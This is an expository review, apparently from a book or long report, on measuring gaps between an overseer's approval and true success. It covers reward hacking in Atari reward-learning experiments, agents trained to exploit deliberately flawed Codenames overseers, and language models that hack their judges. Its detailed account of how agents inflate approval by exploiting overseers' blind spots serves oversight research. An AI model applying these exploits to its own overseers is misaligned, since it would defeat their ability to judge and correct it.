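Approvals and outcomes are often numbers rather than a yes or no. Subtracting one from the other makes sense only if both use the same scale. In the Codenames example, both numbers count words, and the overseer's estimate for "shore" was two words too high. But if a reward model gives an Atari episode a 7.3 and the game gives it 12,000 points, the difference is meaningless.

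A reward model's scores usually have no fixed zero point because the model learns from comparisons. A person says which of two episodes is better, and the model learns scores whose differences predict those choices. Adding 100 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) states that comparisons determine returns (total rewards over an episode) only up to an additive constant. Chandna and colleagues warn that each reward model in their experiments had its own scale, so the curves showed only that a reward rose during training and could not be compared between conditions.

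Standardising the scores does not solve the problem, because rescaling both sets to an average of zero makes the average gap between them zero, however badly the overseer judged the games.

When the scales do match, Lang and colleagues separate the two directions of error:

overestimation = max(0, overseer's score − true score)

underestimation = max(0, true score − overseer's score).

The approval-success gap equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. If an overseer rates one clue two words too high and another two words too low, the gap is zero, but the average overestimation and average underestimation are each one word.

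They use these errors to define two ways training can go wrong, each relative to a reference agent. In deceptive inflation, the overseer's average score for the agent and the average overestimation both rise. In overjustification, underestimation falls, but so does the true score, because the agent spends too much effort looking good. Their example is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting reporting on past work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. A fall in the rejection rate among successes may therefore be a bad sign, since a Codenames agent could achieve it by giving only obvious clues that cover fewer words.

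Lang and colleagues also prove that an agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both if it is optimal by the overseer's scores but not by the true scores. The comparison is with an agent that is optimal by the true scores but not by the overseer's, and the result holds when what happens fully determines what the overseer sees.

Asking the overseer for a probability of winning also puts verdicts and outcomes on one scale, but the overseer needs a reason to answer honestly. Wen and colleagues asked people how confident they were that an answer was correct, but warned against treating the replies as true probabilities. For the programming task, they paid $9 for a correct decision made with full confidence and $1 for an incorrect one. At 75% confidence, the payments were $4 and $2. Someone who was 60% sure could expect $5.80 by claiming certainty but $3.20 by claiming 75%, so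 the payments encouraged exaggeration.

Without a common scale, a researcher can still check whether the overseer ranks the episodes correctly. Reward model benchmarks usually report ranking accuracy, the share of output pairs that the reward model and the true reward rank in the same order. Rank correlation measures agreement across the whole list, from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect match.

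Rank correlation and the share of pairs ordered correctly can both be high even when the games the overseer approves of most are terrible. For example, if 1,000 games all have different true scores, an overseer could put 990 of them in the right order but place the ten worst at the top. The rank correlation would be 0.94, and the overseer would order 98% of all pairs correctly. But an agent trained to earn the highest approval would imitate those ten games.

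Ranking accuracy is a weak guide to what training will produce. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation (2024)* found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the agent trained on it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial (2026)* points out that ranking accuracy treats every wrong ordering as equally harmful, although some errors don't harm training and a few help it. Versions of the measure that account for this usually predicted performance better, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

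*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) adds that the choice of episodes matters. During training, the reward model scores only what the current agent produces, so its accuracy on a fixed set of other outputs may be misleading. A game study should therefore have the overseer rank new episodes from the agent at several points in training, and report the true scores of the episodes ranked highest.

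### Which measures to report together

The four counts for each agent, before and after training, are the most useful thing a study can publish, because readers can calculate all the rates from them. The approval and success rates show whether approval rose without a rise in success. The approval rate among failures and the rejection rate among successes show whether the overseer's treatment of the games changed. The failed share of approvals shows how often someone who relies on an approval would be misled. An agent that loses only five games in 1,000 and gets approval for four of them has a high approval rate among failures, 0.80, but hardly any of its approved games are losses if the overseer also approves most of its wins.

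Each rate also needs a confidence interval based on its own denominator. With 400 losses, an approval rate of 0.40 among losses has a 95% interval of roughly 0.35 to 0.45. With 40 losses, the interval is about 0.25 to 0.55, even if the agent played thousands of games. Studies of strong agents, which rarely lose, may therefore need many games to measure approved failures precisely.

When approval and outcome are numerical scores on the same scale, a study should report overestimation and underestimation separately. If the scales differ, it can report the rank correlation between the two, along with the true scores of the episodes the overseer rated highest. Where luck affects the result or an agent can win by breaking the rules, researchers need to correct the success labels before computing any of these measures.

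### Why these measures do not show intent

An agent can produce any of these numbers without trying to deceive anyone. It may sincerely favour bad clues that the overseer also likes. Even a large rise in approved failures during training shows only that the reward favoured such work. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent that installs software can hide error messages, and a person who sees no errors rates the result more highly. The agent will learn to hide the messages if this earns more reward, whether or not it has any idea what the person believes.

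Whether this counts as deception depends on the definition. *AI Deception (2023)*, a survey, says the traditional definition of lying requires an intention to make someone believe something false. Its own working definition requires only that an AI system systematically cause false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. Lang and colleagues build on that definition, so they define deceptive inflation in terms of the overseer's errors and the agent's reward, with no separate test of what the agent intended.

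The four counts do not test the agent's intent, because such a test would have to change the agent's incentives. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI (2026)* describes a definition by Ward and colleagues under which an agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. To apply this to the clue "shore", a researcher would ask whether the agent would still prefer the clue if the overseer were going to believe in its success anyway. If the agent chose "shore" because it expected the guesser to find three words, it would still have that reason.

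An agent's own report of success is also inconclusive. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation (2026)* checks such reports against a fresh grading of the work, because a conflict with the recorded score might be the grader's mistake. This rules out grader error, but it doesn't show whether the agent lied, since an agent that wrongly believes it won will make the same false report as one that knows it lost.

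Wen and colleagues also looked for signs of deception inside models, using a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. The probe worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write faulty code under certain conditions, but did little better than chance on their models trained by RLHF. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking? (2026)* states that its design does not test strategic deception. It interprets a near-chance probe result as a failure to transfer from one task to another. Such a result does not show that the model lacks an internal signal of its fabrication.

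## Learned approval checked against Atari scores

An early form of this comparison comes from experiments with Atari games in 2017 and 2018. The researchers wanted to use people's judgments of an agent's behavior to train it for tasks that have no score. They tested the idea on games with a score, which they hid from the agent and used to evaluate the result. In these experiments, approval is the reward that a reward model predicts, and the outcome is the game's score.

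### How the agents learned

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on seven Atari games by asking people to compare short video clips of the play. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, kept six of those games and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, in which an agent has to explore a long way to earn points. To help with this, they gave the agents recordings of an expert player. Their main procedure had five steps:

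1. The agent learns to imitate the expert, then plays on its own.
2. A program picks random pairs of clips from the agent's play. Each clip lasts 25 of the agent's steps, or about 1.7 seconds.
3. An annotator chooses the better clip, calls the two equal, or says that they cannot be compared, in which case the researchers discard the pair.
4. The reward model, a neural network that takes screen images as input, adjusts its predictions to fit the annotator's choices.
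5. The agent plays another 100,000 steps and learns to earn more of the predicted reward.

The researchers repeated steps 2 to 5 until the agent had played 50 million steps. By then, the annotator had compared up to 6,800 pairs of clips, covering less than 1% of the agent's play. For the rest, the agent's only feedback came from the reward model.

The reward model assigns a predicted reward r̂(o) to each observation o. Let R_A and R_B be the sums of these rewards over clips A and B. The predicted probability that the annotator prefers A is

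P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

The formula divides the exponential of clip A's total reward by the sum of the exponentials for both clips. The probability is 50% if the totals are equal and 73% if A's total is higher by 1. Training adjusts r̂ to bring these probabilities as close as possible to the recorded choices, with a tie counting half for each clip. Ibarz and colleagues assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, since people sometimes press the wrong key even when one clip is obviously better. This lowers the 73% to about 71%.

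In most of the experiments, a program replaced the human annotator and picked whichever clip had earned more points. The researchers could run many more experiments with these synthetic labels than with people.

### Freezing the reward model

To test the finished reward models, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the most successful run in each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents whose reward model had kept changing, although a fully trained reward model should make learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

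For these three games, the researchers plotted predicted reward and game score over the course of training. Predicted reward rose sharply while the game score plummeted. For comparison, agents trained with regular updates averaged about 35,000 points in Hero, 3,000 in Montezuma's Revenge and 52,000 in Private Eye. The two curves use different units, so the evidence of reward hacking is that they moved in opposite directions, although the plots show only one run per game.

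The researchers attribute the problem partly to timing. Their reward models matched the game score well over 1,000 steps but less precisely over 25. For example, a model might give its reward when the agent reaches towards a key, slightly before the game awards points for taking it. The total predicted reward and the score would normally agree over a whole game, but an agent could collect the predicted reward repeatedly by reaching for the key and drawing back.

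Christiano and colleagues had seen a related failure in Pong, a table-tennis game. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up endless rallies. Those comparisons came from early, unskilled play, so the reward model had captured only part of the game. The frozen models in the later experiment had learned from a whole successful run, but new agents still found ways to exploit them.

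The frozen models probably learned from synthetic labels, because the researchers chose the best of several runs and had only one comparable run with human annotators. If so, the annotator made no mistakes about the points in any clip, and the errors arose when the reward model generalised from a few thousand comparisons to unlabelled situations.

Fresh labels can correct such errors. Once an agent starts to exploit the reward model, clips of the exploit appear among the pairs the annotator compares. The annotator prefers the other clips, and the reward model learns to predict less reward for the exploit. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. With regular updates, the game score sometimes fell while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained many errors, but the drop was temporary. Human labels arrived about every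 six hours, or roughly every 1.2 million steps of play, so an agent could exploit an error for some time before anyone corrected it.

This remedy works only if the annotator recognises the exploit as bad play. Later experiments in a simplified version of Codenames test overseers with built-in flaws. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda that reproduces the diverging curves, says that one of the biggest open questions is whether better reward models can prevent this kind of exploitation in practice.

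### Four reasons for a low score

An agent trained this way can score badly even if the overseer judged every clip correctly. Ibarz and colleagues distinguish four possible causes, and synthetic labels are meant to rule out two of them.

| Cause of a low game score | Possible with synthetic labels | Possible with human labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reward model does not fit the labels | Yes | Yes |
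| The agent does not manage to maximise the predicted reward | Yes | Yes |
| The annotator labels clips wrongly by mistake | No | Yes |
| The annotator wants something other than a high score | No | Yes |

To check the reward model's fit, the researchers plotted its predicted rewards against the points the agent had earned. A perfect model would put all the dots on a straight line. With synthetic labels, the fit was reasonably good in most games, so a low score in those games more likely meant the agent had failed to maximise the reward.

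The researchers added errors to the synthetic labels to estimate the effect of mistakes. Human annotators had made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons. Error rates in this range had little effect on performance in most games but seriously harmed it in Montezuma's Revenge. The rest of the difference between human and synthetic labels could come from annotators who wanted something other than points.

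The separation is imperfect, because the experimenters' own rules for the labels contributed to the low score in Seaquest. The researchers did not tell the agent when it lost a life or when a game ended, because those signals would reveal information about the task. Instead, in every game but Pong, the synthetic annotator applied a penalty at the end of a game. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine that must surface for air, this penalty was too small, so the agents earned more by staying down and shooting until they ran out of air. They averaged about 500 points, compared with 12,400 for an agent trained on the true score.

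A reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), which published the paper, questioned whether the program was a reasonable stand-in for a person, who might not notice the difference between clips worth 2,000 and 2,003 points. The results partly support this doubt. In Q\*bert, where the player changes the colour of a pyramid's tiles by hopping on them, human labels did not show whether the agent had covered one tile or two, while synthetic labels did. But over longer stretches of play, the reward models learned from both kinds of label matched the score well.

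A comparison also doesn't record how much better the preferred option is, no matter who makes it. An annotator who prefers 11 points to 10 gives the same label as one who prefers 100 points to 10. The reward model can learn the difference only from other pairs that happen to include values in between.

### When people want something other than points

Human labels led to scores similar to those from synthetic labels in most games, higher scores in Beamrider, and clearly lower scores in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator marked down clips in which the player died. The game doesn't deduct points for dying, so the human-trained reward model diverged from the score even where the annotator had made no mistake.

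That preference was reasonable. Christiano and colleagues had told their annotators that a clip showing the player's death was definitely bad, and Ibarz and colleagues similarly told theirs to judge only what they could see in the clip. But the agent that learned from these labels became passive. The penalty for dying and the game's sensitivity to labelling mistakes both lowered the score, so we can't tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

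A clearer case comes from Enduro, a racing game that awards points for speed. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues wanted the agent to drive level with the other cars instead of passing them. After about 1,300 comparisons, it did so for much of the game. This would look like mediocre driving by the game's score, and an overseer who approved it would seem to have approved a failure, even though the agent was doing what the researchers had asked.

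In Pong and Breakout, by contrast, the human labels led to play that failed by the annotators' own standards. Under the 2017 instructions for both games, annotators were to treat letting the ball past the paddle as bad. But they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes gained by dropping the ball and then making an easy hit after the restart. The short clips may have contributed, because a clip could show the easy hit without the dropped ball before it, and annotators were told to ignore how the agent had got into its situation.

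Researchers can often tell these cases apart by writing down the goal before training, then checking the agent's play against both that goal and the score. In Enduro, the agent met the written goal but would have scored poorly. In Pong and Breakout, the agent violated the written goal and lost points when it missed the ball.

### A reward model that depended on the score display

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) found a reward model that depended on the score shown on the screen. They trained reward models directly on the points in recorded games, without human comparisons. Then they blurred one part of the screen at a time and measured how much the predicted reward changed.

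The reward model's predictions depended mostly on the ball's position in Breakout and most consistently on the score display in Seaquest. Any change in the Seaquest digits meant that the player had just scored, so the model could use the display without recognizing the numbers. Breakout also shows a score, but it updates one time step after the game gives the reward, which is too late to help predict the reward at each step.

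The researchers then removed the score from the screen without retraining the reward models. The Breakout model still predicted rewards at the right moments, but the Seaquest model's predictions became much noisier. They also trained new agents with and without the score visible, using either the true reward or the learned one, and measured the average true reward each agent earned.

| Game and display | Agent trained on true reward | Agent trained on learned reward |
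| --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934.0 | 540.0 |

These results would not have revealed the leak. In Seaquest, removing the display lowered the score of the agent trained on the learned reward by 24%, but it lowered the score of the agent trained on the true reward by 47%, even though that agent's training did not involve the reward model. In Breakout, where the reward model ignored the display, removing it still lowered the score of the agent trained on the learned reward by 37%. Michaud and colleagues found the leak only by examining the reward model's predictions directly.

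An overseer that can see the score will appear to judge the play well, so a study will count too few approved failures. The same overseer may do badly on work that has no score. Christiano and colleagues therefore covered the score with a black rectangle in all seven games, along with the count of remaining enemy ships in Beamrider and the speedometer in Enduro. Ibarz and colleagues later covered the score too, so their reward models could not have learned to read it.

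A delay like the one in Breakout is not a safe substitute for covering the score. A reward model trained on comparisons of 25-step clips only has to get each clip's total right, so a score display that updates one step late would still reveal almost all of that total. The same problem arises when a language model judges a strategy game from a written log that mentions the current score.

Ibarz and colleagues discovered by accident that when they covered the score slightly differently in the expert's recordings and in the agent's own games, the agent's score fell to zero in the games where it relied most on the recordings. Experimenters therefore need to apply the same cover everywhere. They can then show the overseer the same play with a false score. If the verdict changes, the overseer is still using the display.

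## Training against flawed overseers in a simplified Codenames

In the Atari experiments, fresh labels could correct a reward model because the annotator recognised an exploit as bad play. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) studies overseers who do not recognise exploits. The researchers trained a language model to give clues in a simplified Codenames. Overseers with known blind spots provided its reward, and the researchers kept the true score for comparison. They posted the work on the forum LessWrong on 20 April 2025 under the user names yoav and juan v.

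### The board, the guesser and the overseers

The clue giver sees a board of six good words and four bad words and gives a single clue. The good words belong to its team. The guesser is an embedding model, which turns each word into a vector, or list of numbers, so that related words get similar vectors. It ranks the ten words by their cosine similarity to the clue, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and around 0 for unrelated ones. It guesses from the top of the ranking and stops at the first bad word.

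The true score is the number of good words guessed, which equals the number of good words closer to the clue than the closest bad word. Since the guesser never changes, the same clue on the same board always earns the same score. With a human guesser, the score would also depend on the person.

The clue giver is Llama 2 7B, an open language model from 2023. The researchers first fine-tuned it on clues drawn at random from a list of 3,587 words, regardless of the board. It learned the format this way, but had to learn which clues work through the reinforcement learning that followed.

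Each overseer is a short program that can ask the guesser which of two words is closer to the clue. A flawless overseer uses these answers to find the closest bad word, then counts the good words that beat it. The researchers built in three flaws:

- The negligent overseer ignores two of the four bad words, or one in a weaker version, and so may overrate a clue.
- The lazy overseer ignores two of the six good words and so may underrate a clue.
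- The biased overseer looks at every word but multiplies the similarity of two bad words by 0.5, so it may also overrate a clue.

The following invented board shows how this works. Suppose that the negligent overseer ignores "bank" and "needle".

| Word | Side | Similarity to "shore" | Similarity to "sail" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sand | good | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| wave | good | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| boat | good | 0.47 | 0.60 |
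| glove | good | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| piano | good | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| tiger | good | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| bank | bad | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| storm | bad | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| needle | bad | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| lawyer | bad | 0.07 | 0.04 |

After "shore", the guesser picks "sand" and then the bad word "bank", for a true score of 1. After "sail", it picks "boat", "wave" and then "storm", for a true score of 2. The negligent overseer ignores "bank", so it treats "storm" as the closest bad word to "shore" and counts three good words that are closer. It scores "shore" 3 and "sail" 2, so it prefers "shore", the worse clue.

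A biased overseer that halves the similarity scores of "bank" and "needle" makes the same mistake, because "bank" drops to 0.275, just below "storm". A lazy overseer that ignores "sand" and "tiger" gives "shore" a 0, because it finds no good word closer than "bank".

### Three protocols

In the simplest protocol, direct scoring, the overseer predicts the score and the clue giver receives that prediction as its reward. The other two protocols use AI models to do part of the overseer's work.

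In consultancy, the clue giver also lists its targets, the words it expects the guesser to find. The overseer accepts the clue only if it thinks the guesser will pick all of them. The overseer no longer has to search the good words, so laziness stops mattering. If the clue giver offers "shore" with the targets "sand", "wave" and "boat", the lazy overseer compares them with "bank" and correctly rejects the clue. The negligent overseer still never looks at "bank", so it accepts the clue.

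The critiques protocol adds a second model, trained alongside the clue giver, which makes three critiques of each clue. Each claims that the guesser will pick a certain bad word before a certain target, and the overseer rejects the clue if it judges at least one claim correct. For "shore", the critic could claim that the guesser will pick "bank" before "boat". Even the negligent overseer now compares the two words, scores "bank" at 0.55 and "boat" at 0.47, and rejects the clue. But the biased overseer scores "bank" at only 0.275, so it dismisses the correct critique.

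| Protocol | Covers laziness | Covers negligence | Covers bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct scoring | No | No | No |
| Consultancy | Yes | No | No |
| Critiques | Yes | Yes | No |

Consultancy and critiques change which words the overseer looks at, but bias distorts the comparison that every protocol depends on. The researchers suggest that several overseers with different biases might correct one another, though not if they are all biased in the same direction.

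The entries in this table can be worked out without training. When a protocol covers a flaw, the flawed program and the flawless one return the same verdicts, so training must proceed identically with either. The researchers confirmed this by starting the duplicate runs with the same random seed and stopping them once the first few steps matched. They needed training only to measure how much harm an uncovered flaw does and how well the critic learns its job.

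### Paying the agent to fool the overseer

Consultancy and critiques produce a yes or no, which the researchers had to turn into a reward. They first gave one point per target for an accepted clue and nothing for a rejected one, but the clue giver learned to name only one target. Suppose the guesser finds each target with probability p, independently of the others. Then n targets earn n × pⁿ on average, so adding a second target raises the average only if p is above 1/2, a third only if p is above 2/3, and a fourth only if p is above 3/4. If an accepted clue earns cⁿ instead, the average is (cp)ⁿ, and adding a target raises it whenever p is above 1/c, however many targets there already are. The researchers used a more complicated reward based on this idea and adjusted c for each batch of training.

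They then added an incentive to fool the overseer:

R = Ro + a(Ro − Rr).

R is the clue giver's reward, Ro is the reward based on the overseer's judgment, Rr is the reward a reference overseer would have given, and a sets the strength of the incentive. With a = 0.75 and direct scoring, "shore" earns 3 + 0.75 × (3 − 1) = 4.5 on the invented board, while "sail" still earns 2.

The incentive is useful because one successful training run is weak evidence that an overseer is robust. The agent may have missed a flaw that different training settings or a stronger model could expose. An overseer may also give a 3 to two clues whose true scores are 3 and 1. Ordinary training favors neither clue, but with a = 0.75, the first earns 3 and the second 4.5, so the agent will look for clues like the second. If the true score stays high despite this pressure, the overseer can probably tell good clues from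 bad ones.

When the two overseers agree, the extra term is zero. An earlier version of the term could be nonzero when they agreed, and it made training worse even with a flawless overseer. Using the true score in place of Rr also made training worse, because the rewards in consultancy and critiques are on a different scale from the game's score. In the critiques protocol, the reference is a flawless consultancy overseer that ignores the critic, so the clue giver also benefits when the critic misses something.

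### What the flawed overseers taught

If a clue is chosen without looking at the board, each of the six good words has a one-in-five chance of ranking above all four bad words, so the expected true score is 6/5, or 1.2. The negligent overseer checks only two bad words, so its expected score for the same clue is 6/3, or 2.0. The clue giver starts training with clues of this kind, so the overseer's score should initially exceed the true score by about 0.8 words.

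The next table gives averages over 4,096 random boards after training with direct scoring. Each row except the first describes one training run.

| Overseer | a | True score | Overseer's score | Gap | Overseer accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flawless | 0 or 0.75 | 3.29 | 3.29 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Negligent | 0 | 2.78 | 4.22 | +1.44 | 43% |
| Negligent | 0.75 | 1.73 | 4.00 | +2.27 | 25% |
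| Biased | 0 | 2.69 | 4.26 | +1.57 | 41% |
| Biased | 0.75 | 1.46 | 3.94 | +2.48 | 22% |
| Lazy | 0 | 3.06 | 2.40 | −0.66 | 49% |
| Lazy | 0.75 | 2.71 | 2.30 | −0.41 | 66% |

Without any incentive to cheat, the clue giver trained by the negligent overseer more than doubled its true score from the baseline of 1.2, but the gap also grew from about 0.8 to 1.44. It learned both to give better clues and to exploit the overseer. With a = 0.75, the true score was about one word lower, but the overseer's score was only 0.22 lower. Someone who saw only the overseer's scores would think the two clue givers were almost equally good.

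A milder flaw and a weaker incentive also produced this effect. When the overseer ignored only one bad word, a = 0.375 lowered the true score by about 0.65 but the overseer's score by only about 0.05.

With a flawed overseer and no incentive, the true score tended to level off while the overseer's score kept rising. With the incentive, the true score rose at first and then fell. Both patterns appeared under all three protocols when the protocol did not compensate for the flaw, and they were strongest with direct scoring. A developer who saw only the overseer's score could not have told when to stop training.

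The lazy overseer can only underrate a clue, so the extra term penalizes any merit it fails to see. The clue giver responded by giving clues that had less merit for the overseer to overlook. Overseer accuracy rose from 49% to 66% while the true score fell from 3.06 to 2.71, an example of what Lang and colleagues call overjustification. Judged by overseer accuracy alone, this would have looked like an improvement.

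### Scores on different scales

For consultancy and critiques, the overseer's reported score is the number of targets if it accepted the clue and zero if it rejected it. On the invented board, a flawless overseer would reject "shore" with three targets and score it 0, although the guesser finds one word. A clue can also lead the guesser to words that the clue giver did not list. The overseer's score is therefore usually far below the true score, even when every verdict is correct. The reference score in the next table applies the same rule to the reference overseer's verdicts.

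| Protocol and overseer | a | True score | Overseer's score | Reference score | Overseer accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy, flawless or lazy | 0 or 0.75 | 3.11 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 100% |
| Consultancy, negligent | 0 | 2.70 | 2.10 | 0.83 | 71% |
| Consultancy, negligent | 0.75 | 2.35 | 2.04 | 0.57 | 67% |
| Consultancy, biased | 0 | 2.76 | 2.14 | 0.88 | 71% |
| Consultancy, biased | 0.75 | 2.38 | 2.12 | 0.60 | 65% |
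| Critiques, all but biased | 0 | 2.95 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 91% |
| Critiques, all but biased | 0.75 | 2.87 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 91% |
| Critiques, biased | 0 | 2.60 | 1.90 | 0.22 | 72% |
| Critiques, biased | 0.75 | 2.40 | 2.12 | 0.27 | 65% |

Comparing the overseer's score with the reference score makes more sense than comparing it with the true score. Without the incentive, the negligent overseer credited the clue giver with 2.10 words per game, while a flawless overseer would have credited it with 0.83. The difference of 1.27 rose to 1.47 with the incentive. Subtracting the true score instead gives −1.65 for the flawless consultancy overseer and −0.60 for the negligent one, which makes it look as if both underrated the agent and the negligent one judged better.

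The true score has the same meaning under every protocol. In consultancy with the negligent overseer, a = 0.75 lowered the true score by about 0.3 words and the overseer's score by about 0.05. With direct scoring, the same flaw and value of a had lowered the true score by about one word. With the weaker flaw, the researchers saw no effect in consultancy.

This suggests that consultancy is harder to exploit, but the comparison is imperfect. The incentive multiplies a difference between rewards, and consultancy's rewards are on a different scale, so an incentive of 0.75 does not apply the same pressure in both protocols. The researchers also say that longer training might have produced larger effects.

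The critiques protocol barely responded to the incentive when it covered the flaw, but its 91% accuracy is less reassuring than it looks because the clue giver had learned to list either no targets or all six. A long list made it harder for the critic to hit on a correct objection by chance, and an empty list was the better choice when no clue fitted all six words. If every list had zero or six targets, an average overseer score of 0.78 means that the overseer accepted a list of six in 13% of games, and the reference score of 0.24 means that the list was right in only 4%. About two-thirds of the accepted lists of six were therefore approved failures, meaning that the guesser would not have found all the words. The code guarantees that negligence makes no difference here, but the protocol still depends on a critic that often missed the decisive bad word.

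### Training compared with search

The researchers also replaced the language model with a best-of-N search. The search draws N clues at random from the list used for fine-tuning, finds the targets and critiques that give each one the highest reward, and keeps the clue with the highest reward overall. Its true scores were closest on average to the trained models' when N was 8. With a flawless overseer and direct scoring, the trained model scored 3.29, slightly higher than this search's 3.09.

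The search exploited the overseers more than the trained model did. With the negligent overseer and direct scoring, raising a from 0 to 0.75 lowered the search's true score from 2.16 to 1.12, slightly below the 1.2 expected from a clue chosen without looking at the board. The overseer still gave it 3.83. The researchers are unsure why the search exploited the overseers more, but suggest that it can exploit noise in the embedding model. Some words have similar lists of numbers for no reason a person would recognise. A search that measures every candidate will find these accidental similarities, whereas a language model has to predict them.

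Consultancy did not protect against the search, whose true score fell from 2.16 to 1.09 with the negligent overseer. The trained model's better results in consultancy may therefore reflect the limits of what it had learned, and a more capable clue giver might do as much damage in consultancy as with direct scoring. The difference between search and training also matters for work that replaces training with best-of-N selection, as *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) does for debates between language models.

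### How much checking each protocol needs

With a flawless overseer, direct scoring took an average of 8.96 comparisons per clue, consultancy 4.52 and critiques 2.25. Direct scoring requires checking all the good and bad words, consultancy only the targets and the bad words, and critiques only the three claims. On a larger board, direct scoring would need more comparisons, while three critiques would still need about three at most.

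On this small board, consultancy and critiques needed fewer comparisons per clue than direct scoring, but more in total to reach the same result. The clue giver reached a true score of 2.7 after about 50 training steps with direct scoring, 200 with consultancy and 300 with critiques. Consultancy therefore took roughly twice as many comparisons as direct scoring, and critiques roughly one and a half times as many. A critiques step also took about twice the computing power of a consultancy step, because it trained two models.

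### Whether the result generalises

A program that skips two words is not much like a tired or gullible reader, and Llama 2 was already old when the experiment appeared. The choice of model has mattered before. In the rerun by Chandna and colleagues, the reward hacking disappeared after they switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and made some minor fixes.

A control in the Codenames experiment addresses part of this objection. The same Llama 2 model saw the whole board and scored 3.29 with a flawless overseer, so its lower scores with negligent and biased overseers can't be due to inability alone. The control doesn't show whether the result applies to overseers whose flaws nobody programmed.

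The researchers argue that a successful experiment does not generalise by itself. Anyone who claims that a result generalises should explain how the protocol compensates for the overseer's weakness, and why the same mechanism would work in the real task. Their example is an AI that drafts legislation. An overseer has to read the draft, predict its effects, and decide whether those effects serve the law's purpose. An AI assistant could read the draft and predict its effects, as the critic does when it points to "bank". The overseer would still have to judge the effects, and an error in that judgment would do the same damage as the biased comparison.

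Several studies from 2026 make it possible to check parts of this account on newer models. They use mathematics, code and logic puzzles, where a reference answer or a test measures success, as the score does in the game.

#### Training on a judge's approval

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on school mathematics problems. The model judged its own answers without a reference answer, and training favoured the answers it accepted. The answer format suppressed written reasoning, which kept accuracy low and left many wrong answers to exploit.

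In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used separate judges that did not change during training. He trained two small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) in 12 combinations of model and judge. The judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 combinations where he recorded it, but average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points.

| Study | Model in training | Judge | Approval rate | Accuracy |
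| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhou | Qwen3-4B | The same model | 72% → 94% | 21% → 20% |
| Wang | Qwen2.5-0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Wang | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Wang | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

Zhou and Wang each ran a control that rewarded correct answers instead of approval. In Zhou's control, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and the gap hardly changed. In Wang's, the larger model gained 5.4 points, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 9.6. The smaller model's gain of 2.2 points could have been due to chance, so for that model, a lack of improvement under a judge does not show that the judge was at fault.

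These judges' approval rose without a rise in success, even though nobody programmed them to overlook anything. Unlike the mathematics models, the Codenames model improved a great deal under its flawed overseers. It started out giving random clues, so even an overseer that checks two of the four bad words provided useful guidance. The mathematics models could already solve some of the problems, so they had less to gain from a rough signal.

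Wang's results also suggest that a better judge limits the damage. Late in training, the Qwen2.5 judges with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters accepted 99%, 86% and 47% of the 0.5-billion-parameter model's wrong answers. But size is a poor predictor across model families, since an OLMo-2 judge with 7 billion parameters accepted 89% of them. Most of the accepted wrong answers were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one, every step was right until the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

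#### Biases that judges share

Zhou's study is relevant to the idea that overseers with different biases could correct one another. He had judges from three model families grade the answers and counted an answer as accepted only if all three approved it. In one run, the panel accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 55% after, although training had targeted only one of the judges. Plausible mistakes fooled the three judges in much the same way, even though the judges came from different developers.

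Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer first worked far better. It then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, even though it could still see the answer it was judging. When Zhou only told it to recompute the solution and compare, it accepted 71.9%. This is more encouraging than the Codenames experiment, where no protocol could repair bias. However, the method works only if the judge can solve the problem itself, and scalable oversight is mainly about work that the overseer can't do.

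#### Critics outside the game

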